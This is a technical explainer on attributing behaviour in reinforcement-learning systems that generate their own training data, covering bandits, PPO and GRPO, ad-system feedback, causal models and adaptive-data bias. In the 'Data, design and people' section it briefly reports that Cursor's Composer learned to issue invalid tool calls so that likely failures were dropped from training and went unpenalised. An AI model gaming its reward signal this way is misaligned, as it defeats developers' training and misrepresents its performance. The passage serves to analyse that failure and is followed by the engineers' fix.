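# Attribution in reinforcement-learning systems that influence their own training data

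## How a learning system comes to produce its own training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for the results. Nobody shows the system the correct action, so it has to try actions to find out which ones lead to higher reward. It chooses actions using its policy, a function that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is determined by adjustable numbers called parameters. In online reinforcement learning, the system alternates between acting with its current policy and updating that policy on the data it has just collected. A stretch of experience collected by running the current policy is called a rollout.

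Because of this alternation, the learner helps produce the data it learns from. Its actions determine what it can record, the records change the policy, and the changed policy determines the next actions. Hu, Wu and colleagues call this a circular dependency between data and model in *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025). It complicates attribution, which means determining how much of an outcome is due to a given cause. Explaining the policy by its data also requires explaining the data, which depends partly on the policy.

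### One round of learning

The smallest system with this property is a two-armed bandit: a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine levers whose odds it does not know. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, writes one out in full. The whole policy is a single number θ, the probability of pulling arm 1. Each pull leaves a record with two entries, the arm and the reward R, which is 1 if the arm paid and 0 if it did not. The learner then updates:

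logit(new θ) = logit(θ) + η · w · R · g

Here logit(θ) is the logarithm of the odds θ/(1 − θ), η is the learning rate, and w is a weight that equals 1 in an ordinary run. The last factor, g, is 1/θ after a pull of arm 1 and −1/(1 − θ) after a pull of arm 0. Dividing by the probability of the pull makes the update larger when a rarely pulled arm yields a reward, which compensates for the arm being pulled less often.

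Suppose θ = 0.5 and η = 0.5, and the first pull is arm 1 and pays. The logit rises from 0 to 1, and θ rises to about 0.73. This single payout changes both the policy and the data the learner is likely to see next, since the chance that the second record is about arm 1 rises from 50% to 73%. If the second pull is arm 1 and pays, θ rises to 0.84. If it is arm 0 and pays, θ falls to 0.30.

A record's effect can also depend on when it arrives. A payout from arm 1 moves θ by 23 percentage points when θ is 0.5, but by only 4 points when θ is 0.9. Rege therefore attaches attribution to an occurrence, meaning one training record as the learner used it at one moment in one training run.

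### The same round in a language model

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) sets out the standard way to fit a language model to this scheme. The situation is the prompt plus all the text generated so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The reward often arrives only at the end, such as 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 if it is not. In each round, the model generates several answers to each prompt in a batch, and a checker scores them. Training then makes the tokens of the better answers more probable and those of the worse answers less so, and the updated model generates the answers for the next batch. The data therefore include only the solution methods that appear in the model's own answers.

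Raw reward is a crude signal because a correct answer to an easy problem provides little information. Most algorithms instead use the advantage, which estimates how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same situation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, estimates that average from a group of answers to the same prompt. If one answer in four is right, the mean reward is 0.25, so the right answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, before any rescaling.

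Much of the work on attribution concerns an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). Rollouts take a lot of computation, so engineers want to train on each batch several times. But the batch reflects the behavior of the policy that collected it, and after a few training steps the policy has changed. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps on one batch often produced destructively large changes. PPO therefore divides each recorded action's probability under the policy in training by its probability under the policy that collected the data. This ratio starts at 1. If the action has a positive advantage, raising the ratio above a cap, typically 1.2, no longer improves the training objective; if the advantage is negative, lowering the ratio below 0.8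 no longer does. The objective still penalizes changes in the wrong direction in full.

On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the objective with this clipping averaged 0.82. The same objective with no limit averaged −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes but does not forbid them, so the policy that collects the next batch of data usually stays close to the one that collected the last.

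### Where the loop occurs and how fast it turns

Advertising systems influenced their own training data well before language models did. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes the engine that placed ads on Bing's search pages. A statistical model estimated how likely users were to click on each ad, and those estimates helped decide which ads appeared. Users could click only on the ads that appeared, and their clicks became training data for later models. Recommendation systems for films, news or products work in much the same way. Both kinds of system also affect their data more slowly, by changing how people behave. For example, users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore ads, and advertisers revise their bids when returns change. Bing's engine served thousands of pages a second, but Bottou and colleagues say such reactions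 take a few weeks to become measurable.

The learning loop runs at very different speeds in different systems. A bandit can update after every pull, while language-model training works in batches. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that a training method called PACE reached its best accuracy after 2 hours and 54 minutes, within the first 300 training steps, which works out to an update roughly every half minute or somewhat slower.

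Many systems no longer alternate between generating data and training on it. As *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains, the machines that generate answers keep working with their own copies of the policy while another part of the system updates it, so some of the data come from an outdated policy. Engineers call this lag staleness. Long answers take longer to generate and so accumulate more of it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* warns that a rule ranking data by raw age may therefore reject harder problems disproportionately, which would change what the model trains on.

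Other loops pass through a product that people are using. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer on users' responses to the model's own output. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a full cycle takes about five hours. In that time they collect billions of tokens of interaction, turn users' responses into rewards, update the model, test it for regressions and deploy it. They value the speed because it keeps the data "fully or almost-fully on-policy", meaning generated by the same model that is being trained. A developer who trains its next release on conversations with an earlier one creates the same kind of loop over months. By then the product, its users and the training method may also have changed, so there are more possible causes to separate.

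### Removing one record

Most methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its data come from settings where the model does not influence its own training data. Suppose a developer trains an image classifier on a million photographs and wants to know what one of them contributed. The developer can imagine retraining without that photograph while the other 999,999 stay the same. Influence functions and similar techniques estimate the result without retraining the model. Their approximations differ, but as Rege points out, they all assume that changing one training point does not change the data that come later.

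The assumption fails in the bandit. If the first record's weight w is set to 0, the learner receives the payout but does not learn from it. The probability that the second pull is arm 1 then stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.73, so removing the record changes how later records are generated. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits a record's influence into two parts. The optimization effect comes through later parameter updates on unchanged data, and the sampling effect comes from the changed policy collecting different data. The two are usually entangled, because different data lead to different updates, which in turn change the data collected.

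### Structural causal models

Researchers use structural causal models to define precisely what "removing" a record means. Such a model has one equation for each variable, which determines the variable's value from other variables and from background factors outside the model. It also includes a probability distribution for those background factors. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged.

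Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with a clinic that has two treatments, 0 and 1. The background factor is a patient's age U, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. Their second equation contains a free coefficient, here set to 0.1:

- Treatment: X = 1 if U < 0.8, otherwise X = 0.
- Recovery: Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.1·X, otherwise Y = 0.

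In the clinic's records, 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recover and nobody on treatment 0 does. Treatment 1 looks better only because the physician gives treatment 0 exclusively to the oldest fifth of patients. If we intervene by deleting the physician's equation and giving everyone the same treatment, 40% recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1, so treatment 0 is better.

A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened. For example, would a patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover have recovered with treatment 0? We can infer from the outcome that this patient's age lies between 0.3 and 0.8. We then keep that age range, replace the treatment equation to assign treatment 0, and work out recovery again. Patients between 0.3 and 0.4 would have recovered, so the probability that this patient would have recovered is one fifth. Neither the clinic's recovery rates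 nor a randomized trial of the two treatments would give this number without further assumptions, because it depends on how the same patient would respond to both.

Deploying a policy is also an intervention, because it replaces the physician's rule with the learner's. An online learner therefore intervenes again with every update, so a model of the loop has to include the update rule among its equations. Removing a record then means setting w to 0 in one update equation and leaving the others unchanged. The analyst must still choose whether to keep the later records as they were or let the changed learner collect new ones, and the two choices can give different answers.

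### Data, design and people

A behaviour can be attributed to data, design or people, and an episode at Cursor shows how different these answers can be. Cursor's Composer issues tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format, to read files or run commands. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, a valid attempt risked a negative reward, while an invalid call carried no penalty because the example never reached training. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid calls on such tasks. The engineers fixed this by keeping those calls and counting them as negative examples.

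Data attribution looks for the training records that pushed the policy this way. The plausible candidates are the valid attempts that failed and were penalized, which made the alternatives to them more likely. But a ranking of training records by influence omits the discarded examples because they never entered training. Their absence was the main cause of the problem.

Under the design account, we instead vary the filter and compare what Composer learned with what it would have learned if the broken calls had been kept in. Bottou and colleagues focus on questions like this, such as how an ad engine would have performed if a different model had been in place while the data came in. A design change can alter every later record, so adding up the influence of single records can't replace this comparison.

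Causal contribution alone does not determine who is accountable for the behaviour. The users whose responses became rewards helped to cause what Composer learned, but hardly anyone would hold them accountable for a filter they had never heard of. Accountability also depends on who could have foreseen the effect, who could have prevented it, and what legal or other duties they had.

### Credit assignment

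Credit assignment is an older problem in reinforcement learning that sounds like attribution. The learner has to work out which of its actions earned a reward. For language models, this gets harder as answers and tasks get longer. Zhang's survey, which covers 69 papers up to July 2026, gives about 500 tokens for an answer to an easy mathematics problem and over 30,000 for a hard one, while a model working as an agent may take a hundred turns or more before it receives any reward. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when a long task fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty as the mistake.

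In credit assignment, Zhang defines an action's credit as the difference in expected reward between taking that action and taking another in the same situation, with the same policy continuing afterward. Attribution instead changes what the learner learned from a record and compares the resulting policies. Even credit can be impossible to determine from logs alone. Zhang constructs two worlds that produce identical text, actions and rewards, although the action raises the expected reward by one half in one world and lowers it by one half in the other.

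Credit assignment produces the advantage stored in each training record, and attribution measures how that record, including its advantage, changed the policy. Hu and colleagues examined the records that most harmed learning in FrozenLake, a small navigation game, and found that many had advantages of the wrong sign, which marked poor moves as good and good moves as poor. In those cases, the harm that attribution detected came from a mistake in credit assignment.

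## What changes and what stays fixed when the policy is updated

Each policy update is an intervention, but a narrow one. The probability of one round of experience is a product of three mechanisms:

P(s, a, r) = P(s) · π(a | s) · P(r | s, a)

An update replaces only the policy π, which picks an action a in each situation s. The situation mechanism P(s), which determines which situations arise, and the reward mechanism P(r | s, a), which determines the reward r that follows, stay fixed. In tasks with several steps, the next situation s′ depends on the current situation and action, so the situation mechanism is P(s′ | s, a) instead. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) calls replacing the policy a policy intervention. The simplest kind of intervention sets the action to a single value.

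Suppose arm 1 of the bandit pays 60% of the time and arm 0 pays 30%. At θ = 0.5, the average reward is 0.45. After a payout from arm 1 raises θ to 0.73, the average is 0.52. The new records contain more pulls of arm 1 and more payouts, but each arm still pays at the same rate as before.

In language-model training, the prompts usually come from a fixed collection and the scoring stays the same, so the policy is the only mechanism that changes. The partial answers that the model continues also change with every update, but only because the policy writes them. Each chosen token is still appended to the text in the same way. Mechanisms that stay fixed cancel out when we compare two policies, which under some conditions lets us reuse old data.

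### When the environment responds

The situation and reward mechanisms stay fixed only if nothing outside the learner reacts to it. Creager and colleagues describe a bank that lends to applicants above a certain credit score. Repayment raises an applicant's score and default lowers it, so the bank's loans change the scores it sees later. In another example, a developer repeatedly retrains a classifier, such as a speech recognizer, on its current users, and people it serves badly tend to leave. Each group's speech stays the same, but the mix of groups changes. Overall accuracy can even rise, because the badly served group makes up a shrinking share of the data.

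The reward mechanism can also change in response to the policy. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot that does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which reduces the later rewards for both. If each day of running lowers both rewards by 1%, a robot that always runs earns 7.94 on day 24, less than the 8 it would have earned by always walking. But running still looks better on that day, because walking with worn motors would earn only 6.35.

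Whether a mechanism counts as changed depends partly on what we include in the situation. If the situation includes motor wear, one fixed rule describes the robot at all times. Chandak and colleagues point out that any such history can be treated as one long episode of a larger process with fixed rules. However, standard methods for long episodes assume that the learner can return to earlier states, and a health system cannot return to the public health conditions of a past decade.

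### Telling the sources of change apart

The training data can change because the learner updated its policy, because the environment responded to the learner, or because of outside drift that would have happened anyway. Developers can usually identify the learner's updates because they have its parameters. The environment's response and outside drift are much harder to tell apart because both change how situations and rewards are generated.

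*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes by the mechanism that changed, and notes that different changes can look alike in the overall distribution of the data. For example, suppose severely ill patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the recorded link between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as before at every level of severity. The classification helps identify what changed, but it doesn't identify who or what caused the change. A hospital's patient population can grow sicker because it is ageing, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives as an example of outside drift, or because the hospital's own model changed who gets admitted.

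A single run rarely shows whether the policy or an outside cause changed performance, because the policy changes as time passes. If the robot runs every day, its records are equally consistent with wear from running and with ordinary rust. Chandak and colleagues show that methods that assume outside causes will keep choosing to run, and so make the damage worse. The record of walking can also mislead, because if the robot mostly ran while the data came in, the reward for walking will have declined even though walking does no damage. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume a fixed rule for how performance changes, in which today's performance and policy determine the probabilities for tomorrow's performance.

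Drift can also distort comparisons between actions. Suppose two identical arms each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 in the first half of a run and 0.4 in the second, and a reward of 0 otherwise. If the learner pulls arm 1 on 20% of rounds in the first half and 80% in the second, arm 1 averages 0.44 over the whole run and arm 0 averages 0.56. Comparing them within each half removes the difference, but the analyst has to know when the drift occurred.

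Deliberately varying the predictions gives better evidence. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary drift detectors could not distinguish drift caused by a model from other drift. The paper's alternative temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a checkerboard pattern, which divides a feature's range into blocks, gives neighboring blocks opposite labels, and swaps the labels at regular intervals. If predictions influence which cases arrive, the number of cases in a block should change in response to the swaps, whereas drift from other causes would not be expected to follow their schedule.

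In simulations where predictions made the cases they targeted less common, this method detected strong feedback in at least 94% of runs and weaker feedback in half. Across all experiments, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback. It failed on a credit-card dataset in which 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. All the feedback in these tests was simulated, and real use would require giving some people predictions known to be wrong, which may be unacceptable for loans or diagnoses.

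*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) proposes a milder intervention, which adds small random noise to a live system's predictions and checks whether its later predictions change with that noise. More noise makes the measurement of feedback more precise, but as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out, it also makes the predictions worse for everyone who relies on them.

### Bias in data that a learner collects

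Averages computed from a learner's own records can be wrong even if the environment never changes. Suppose arms A and B each give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. We pull each arm once, then pull the one that gave the higher reward again, tossing a coin if they tie. Each row below has probability 1/4.

| First result from A | First result from B | Third pull | Expected average of A's results |
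|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | B | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | A or B, by coin | 0.875 |
| 0 | 0 | A or B, by coin | 0.125 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, although A's true rate is 0.5. By symmetry, the same holds for B. If A starts with a payout, it is more likely to get another pull, which on average brings its score back toward 0.5. If A starts with a failure, it is more likely to keep its score of 0.

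The bias arises because we divide each run's payouts by a number of pulls that depends on those payouts. The individual rewards are not distorted. On average, A gets 1.5 pulls and 0.75 payouts, and 0.75/1.5 is 0.5.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that this happens under a broad class of rules that meet two conditions. Raising an arm's average must never make the rule less likely to choose that arm, other things being equal, and the results of an arm that is not chosen must not affect the choice among the others. Under these conditions, no arm's expected average after a fixed number of rounds exceeds its true mean, and the two are equal only if the arm's results do not affect how often the learner pulls it. The theorem covers the greedy rule in our example and several common bandit algorithms that also explore. *Are sample means in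 multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) illustrates the result with three arms, 200 pulls and 10,000 repetitions, in which every arm's average was too low.

More data reduce bias only slowly relative to the standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty. In *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) studied UCB1, an algorithm that adds a bonus to each arm's average, with larger bonuses for arms it has pulled less, and pulls the arm with the highest total. Unless an arm is the single best one, the ratio of its bias to its standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the total number of pulls. Going from a thousand pulls to a million therefore reduces the ratio by about 29%. Algorithms that explore more have less bias but earn less reward.

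A common correction weights each record in inverse proportion to the probability of the action taken. This requires every arm to have some chance of being pulled, so it does not work for UCB1, which always gives one arm probability 1 and the others probability 0. Wang and colleagues instead suggest using their formula to correct the bias directly.

### Reinforcement bias

A different problem arises when the recorded rewards themselves are wrong. Li, Luo and Zhang (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, consider a firm that sets its advertising A according to the number of users S on its website. Its true profit is θ\*·S·A − ½A², where θ\* measures how well the advertising works. If advertising does not affect future user numbers, the best policy is A = θ\*·S. But suppose the recorded profit is too high by βA² on average. A firm that follows the policy A = θ·S and estimates θ\* by regression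 then gets θ\* + βθ. If it uses that estimate as its next policy, we have:

new θ = θ\* + β · θ

If θ\* = 0.25, β = 0.5 and the firm starts with the correct policy, its first estimate is 0.375, its second is about 0.44, and later estimates approach θ\*/(1 − β) = 0.5. A single analysis would have been off by 0.125, but repeated updating doubles the error to 0.25. Li and colleagues call this reinforcement bias. By the end, the firm advertises twice as much as it should and its true profit is zero, although its recorded profit has doubled. If advertising also attracts future users, the bias is larger, reaching 0.36 in the most extreme case Li and colleagues calculated.

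Their correction uses an instrumental variable, which shifts the situation or the action but is unrelated to the error in the reward. For example, consumer sentiment may raise both website traffic and sales without appearing in the data. A randomized change to the site's design alters traffic but not sentiment, so it can serve as an instrument. The algorithm estimates how situations and actions vary with the instrument and learns their value from only that variation. In a task with several steps, the instrument must also have no separate effect on the next situation.

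Li and colleagues distinguish this "causal exploration" from ordinary exploration, in which the learner tries actions that currently look inferior. Ordinary exploration produces more records, but the rewards in those records contain the same error.

Simulations tested the correction in two standard algorithms. In the hardest setting, the correct actions ranged from about 0.33 to 0.86. An actor-critic algorithm, which alternates between evaluating its policy and improving it, had an average error of at most 0.034, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the correct action about 95% to 97% of the time. A Q-learning algorithm, which learned from data collected by a fixed, poorly chosen policy, had an average error of up to 0.050. Its intervals contained the correct action only 65% to 74% of the time, so the instrument did not make up for poor data collection.

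### Why an agent's own actions can be unconfounded

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) seems to conflict with these results. It argues that when an agent learns from its own experience, no hidden factor confounds its actions by influencing both the action and the reward, because the agent has access to everything that determined its choice. The formal condition, action sufficiency, requires the learner to observe all the direct causes of its actions. When this condition holds, the probability of a reward given an observed action equals its probability if we intervene to impose that action.

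They illustrate the condition with a player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. The shot scores if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not, and each is healthy with probability 1/2. A coach who cannot observe the player's health sees half of all close-range shots score. But if the coach orders a close-range shot, it scores only a quarter of the time, since the player may be unwell. Players who know their own health don't have this problem, because when healthy and close to the goal, they score with half their shots whether they chose to shoot or were told to.

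This is compatible with the bias in sample averages. In our two-armed example, the choice of the third pull depends only on earlier results and a coin flip, so nothing confounds it, and every pull pays with probability 1/2. Schulte and Poupart's result concerns these probabilities and does not imply that an average from a short record will estimate them without bias.

The remedy for reinforcement bias depends on where the reward error comes from. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, each action was the sum of two random components, one of which also corrupted the reward. The learner did not take that component into account, so action sufficiency failed and an instrument could help. Suppose instead that advertising itself inflates recorded profit, because the staff who evaluate campaigns exaggerate the results of large ones. The learner can then correctly estimate the effect of advertising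 on recorded profit, as Schulte and Poupart argue, but recorded profit is the wrong target. The firm needs a better measure of profit. An instrument will generally not help, because anything that shifts advertising also shifts the exaggeration.

Schulte and Poupart also assume that the situation and reward mechanisms stay fixed. If they drift, the date can influence both the action and the reward, as with the two identical arms that averaged 0.44 and 0.56. Even an online learner needs a structural causal model to answer hindsight questions, such as whether a pass would have led to a goal, given that the shot missed.

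### How control can erase a correlation

Successful control can hide a causal effect. A heater that keeps a house at 20 degrees produces more heat on cold days, so its output closely follows the weather. Indoor temperature barely varies and has almost no correlation with the heater's output, even though the heater keeps the house warm.

In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a controller of this kind. The controller's output directly affected the variable it controlled, but the correlation between them was only 0.002. The outside disturbance affected the output only through that variable, yet its correlation with the output was −0.999. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that a direct cause will be correlated with its effect. More data does not help them here, because the correlation is missing as a result of the controller working well.

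A controller's actions may still reveal a cause that is hard to detect in the outcome. Xu and Mendelson (2024), in *Learning Service Slowdown using Observational Data*, studied a system that sends each new job to the server with the shortest queue. When one server slows down, its queue starts to grow, the system sends it fewer jobs, and the queues even out again. They proved that as the system approaches full load, the chance of identifying the slow server from individual queue lengths falls toward zero. They therefore looked at where the system would send a new job at each moment. In a simulation with 30 servers, this measure clearly distinguished the slow server, while average queue lengths gave little sign of it.

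In a learning system, a steady reward is weak evidence that the policy has no effect, so it helps to record the policy's choices as well as the results. In one of the simulations by Gower-Winter and colleagues, a classifier pushed the incoming data toward a stable distribution. Once the data stopped changing, there was no drift to detect, so they concluded that a test for feedback has to take place before the system settles.

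## Writing the loop as equations over time

Indexing each variable by time removes the cycle between policy and data. The parameters at round t, θₜ, help cause that round's data, zₜ, which help cause the next parameters, θₜ₊₁. In the chain θ₀ → z₀ → θ₁ → z₁ → θ₂, no arrow leads back to an earlier variable, because a policy cannot affect data generated before it existed.

Researchers call this unrolling the loop. *CITS* (2025), which presents a method for analyzing neural recordings, distinguishes the unrolled graph, which has a separate node for each variable at each time, from the rolled graph, which has one node per variable. A learner's rolled graph has arrows from θ to z and from z to θ, and they form a cycle because the graph leaves out the time indices.

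Leaving out time can also give wrong numbers. Großmann, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *ORCA*, simulated 100 people whose exercise improved their later health and whose poor health reduced their exercise a year later. They then calculated how healthy people would be in year 12 if everyone exercised a fixed amount for the first ten years. A static model, which treated each measurement as a separate case, gave biased estimates at every level of exercise, even though it adjusted for age. It could not represent benefits that build up over years. Two models that kept the order of events came close to the true values.

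### The loop example

A model with one parameter is enough to follow an effect around the loop. Suppose a video service recommends θ hours of football a week to each user. Users watch c hours anyway, plus b hours for every hour the service recommends, plus some random variation. At the end of the week, the service moves θ part of the way toward what users watched:

- Viewing: zₜ = c + b · θₜ + noiseₜ
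- Update: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η · (zₜ − θₜ)

Let η = 0.5, b = 0.8, c = 1 and the initial θ = 5. Without noise, users watch 1 + 0.8 · 5 = 5 hours, which matches θ, so θ stays at 5. Now suppose a cup final adds one hour to viewing in week 0 and there is no other noise.

| Week | Recommended hours (θ) | Hours watched (z) | Rise in θ due to the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
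| 2 | 5.45 | 5.36 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 5.405 | 5.324 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 5.3645 | 5.2916 | 0.3645 |

The final raises θ by 0.5 at the first update, and three weeks later θ is still 0.3645 higher than it would have been.

To see why the effect fades so slowly, suppose θ is higher by d than it would have been without the final. Viewing is then higher by b · d. The update keeps a share 1 − η of the old θ and adds a share η of the viewing, so the difference in the following week is:

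(1 − η) · d + η · b · d = [1 − η(1 − b)] · d

With our numbers, the factor in brackets is 0.9. The constant c and any other noise cancel because they are the same with and without the final. If users ignored the recommendations, b would be 0 and the effect would halve every week. With b = 0.8, the effect takes about seven weeks to halve, and with b = 1 it would never fade.

Because every week has its own copy of both equations, we can intervene on a single week. If we hold viewing in week 1 at 5 hours, we replace only that week's viewing equation, and θ in week 2 becomes 5.25 instead of 5.45. An engineer who lowers η to 0.1 replaces the update equation in every week. The final then raises θ by only 0.1 at first, but the decay factor becomes 0.98, so from week 20 onward more of the final's effect remains than with the higher η.

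We could also substitute the viewing equation into the update and get θₜ₊₁ = 0.9 · θₜ + 0.5 · (c + noiseₜ). This produces the same values of θ, but it leaves no viewing equation to replace. In *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, Boeken and Mooij (2026) point out that rewriting a system like this can preserve its solutions while changing its causal graph and the effects of interventions. So for attribution, we need to keep the learner's equation separate from the users'.

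### Settable systems

Judea Pearl's standard structural causal model does not fit all the learning systems that economists study. It allows only a finite number of variables, while a learner that runs indefinitely has infinitely many. It also requires the equations to have exactly one solution. *Settable Systems* (White and Chalak, 2009) removes both restrictions and extends the model to systems that optimize, reach an equilibrium or learn.

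In their framework, each variable has a response, which is the value its own equation produces, and a setting, which is a value we impose. An intervention is a change from one setting to another, and its direct effect is the resulting difference in another variable's response. Features that cannot vary within the model, such as the loss function the learner minimizes, are attributes and cannot be causes.

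The analyst must also specify which variables are free to respond together. White and Chalak illustrate this with a learner that fits a straight line to data. Suppose the input X has mean 1 and mean square 2, and the best line is 1 + 2X. If we change the intercept from 1 to 0 and let only the slope respond, the best slope rises from 2 to 2.5. If both are free to respond, neither causes the other, because both depend only on the data. An effect inside a learner is therefore defined only relative to a choice of which variables may adjust. When we remove a training record, we must similarly choose whether the later data may change.

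Their example of machine learning with feedback uses a general algorithm that Kushner and Clark published in 1978. In simplified notation, it has two equations:

- Learning: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + λₜ · M(ξₜ, θₜ, ζₜ₊₁)
- Feedback: ξₜ₊₁ = R(ξₜ, θₜ₊₁, ζₜ₊₁)

Here θ is what the learner knows, λ is its learning rate, and M is its learning method. The variable ξ is an action or internal state that responds to what the learner knows, and ζ is input from outside. In the full version, M and R can depend on the whole history of ξ, and R can also depend on the whole history of θ. The loop example is a special case in which ξ is viewing, ζ is the noise, M is ξ − θ, and R is c + bθ + ζ. The same form covers recurrent neural networks and groups of agents that learn while competing with each other.

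White and Chalak index each variable by a time, an agent and one of that agent's decisions or pieces of knowledge. Each response becomes a setting for what comes later, so the system runs forward in time. If we know M and R, we can change any setting and calculate everything that follows. The developer of a deployed learner wrote M, but R includes how users respond, which the framework doesn't estimate.

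### Whole trajectories as variables

*From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) treats the entire course of a quantity over time as a single variable. One of its examples has two weights in a row, with springs connecting them to each other and to fixed walls. The motion of each weight is a function of the motion of the other. An intervention replaces one weight's equation so that the weight follows a chosen path, such as a steady oscillation. The model then gives the motion that the other weight eventually settles into.

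In the loop example, we can similarly force viewing to alternate between 6 and 4 hours. From any starting point, θ settles into alternating between about 4.67 and 5.33. Rubenstein and colleagues require this kind of stability for every variable. When we force all the others to follow permitted paths, the remaining variable must approach the same long-run path wherever it starts.

Their model is therefore useful for studying the effects of lasting changes, such as a new recommendation rule, but not of single records. The cup final's effect on θ shrinks toward zero, so it does not appear in a model of long-run behavior. The model also has no randomness, and Rubenstein and colleagues left estimating it from data to future work.

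*Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Boeken and Mooij, 2024) extended the approach to systems with noise and hidden common causes. Its variables include the early part of each path as well as its long-run behavior. Boeken and Mooij's 2026 paper applies the approach to a ring of three bacterial genes, in which each gene's protein suppresses the next gene. Disabling the first gene replaces its equation with a constant zero. The second gene, no longer suppressed, becomes highly active and strongly suppresses the third.

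Boeken and Mooij prove that, under certain conditions, intervening on one variable cannot affect another unless a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second, even in systems with cycles. But if θ and z are whole trajectories, arrows run both ways between them, so the theorem doesn't rule out any effects between them. Boeken and Mooij therefore also show how to split each trajectory into shorter intervals, so that we can conclude, for example, that viewing in week 3 cannot have affected θ in week 2.

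Dynamic structural equation modeling, despite its similar name, is a statistical method from psychology for analyzing repeated measurements of many people, such as mood ratings taken several times a day. It estimates how strongly a person's mood at one time predicts their mood at the next, and how this differs between people. A dynamic structural causal model instead defines what would happen under an intervention. Estimates from the psychological method support conclusions about interventions only with additional assumptions, such as that no unmeasured factor influences both ratings.

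### An advertising system that learns

Bottou and colleagues had access to a real system and could test their answers. They describe each Bing search page with eight equations, which determine the query, the eligible ads, the bids, the scores the engine gives the ads, the ads shown, the prices, the clicks and the revenue. The engineers know six of these equations because they designed them, but not the two that describe how users write queries and click. Bottou and colleagues represent feedback by linking copies of the page model, so that the ads and clicks on one page influence what the same user wants from the next.

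The engineers can replace one of the equations, such as the one for scores, and run the logged inputs through the new version to calculate an outcome, if they know every equation between the change and that outcome. This lets them recalculate which ads would have won an auction, but not whether users would have clicked on them.

To estimate how a change to the system would affect clicks, Bottou and colleagues randomize part of the system and reweight the results. Suppose a search engine tosses a fair coin on each page to choose between a low and a high threshold for showing ads. Pages with the low threshold average 0.30 clicks, and pages with the high one average 0.20. To estimate the average if 80% of pages had used the low threshold, we weight those pages by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the others by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which gives 0.28 clicks. We don't need to know the equation for how users respond,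 because it is the same in both cases and cancels out of the weights.

In the real experiment, they took the threshold score that an ad needs to appear above the search results and multiplied it by a random number, which was between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages. They collected 22 million pages over five weeks and estimated how many ads, clicks and dollars other thresholds would have produced. As a check, they ran a separate group of pages with thresholds about 18% lower, and the results closely matched the estimates. The randomization slightly increased the number of ads above the results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

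This is strong evidence about one link in the loop. The estimates deliberately exclude later reactions by users and advertisers, so the engineers randomized page views without regard to who the user was. The method is harder to use over longer sequences because the weights multiply. If ten linked pages each have a weight of 1.6, the whole sequence has a weight of about 110, so a few sequences can dominate the estimate. Even for single pages, Bottou and colleagues discard results with very large weights and widen the uncertainty range to compensate.

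They also unroll the training loop into a series of experiments in which data from earlier rounds determine the parameters of the next. They use this to choose good parameters rather than to trace an outcome back to earlier data. They consider it practically impossible to model several weeks of linked auctions, so for slow reactions they study small changes to a system that has already settled.

### What the equations leave unsolved

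Bottou and colleagues note that once we link every page the engine has ever served, we have "one large trial producing a single data point." We can still estimate an equation from one run if the same equation applies many times. A hundred weeks of viewing give a hundred observations of b if b stays constant, but only one observation of each value if b changes every week. A single run may also include only a narrow range of values. If θ has always stayed near 5, we can learn little from the records about how users would respond to 10 hours of recommendations.

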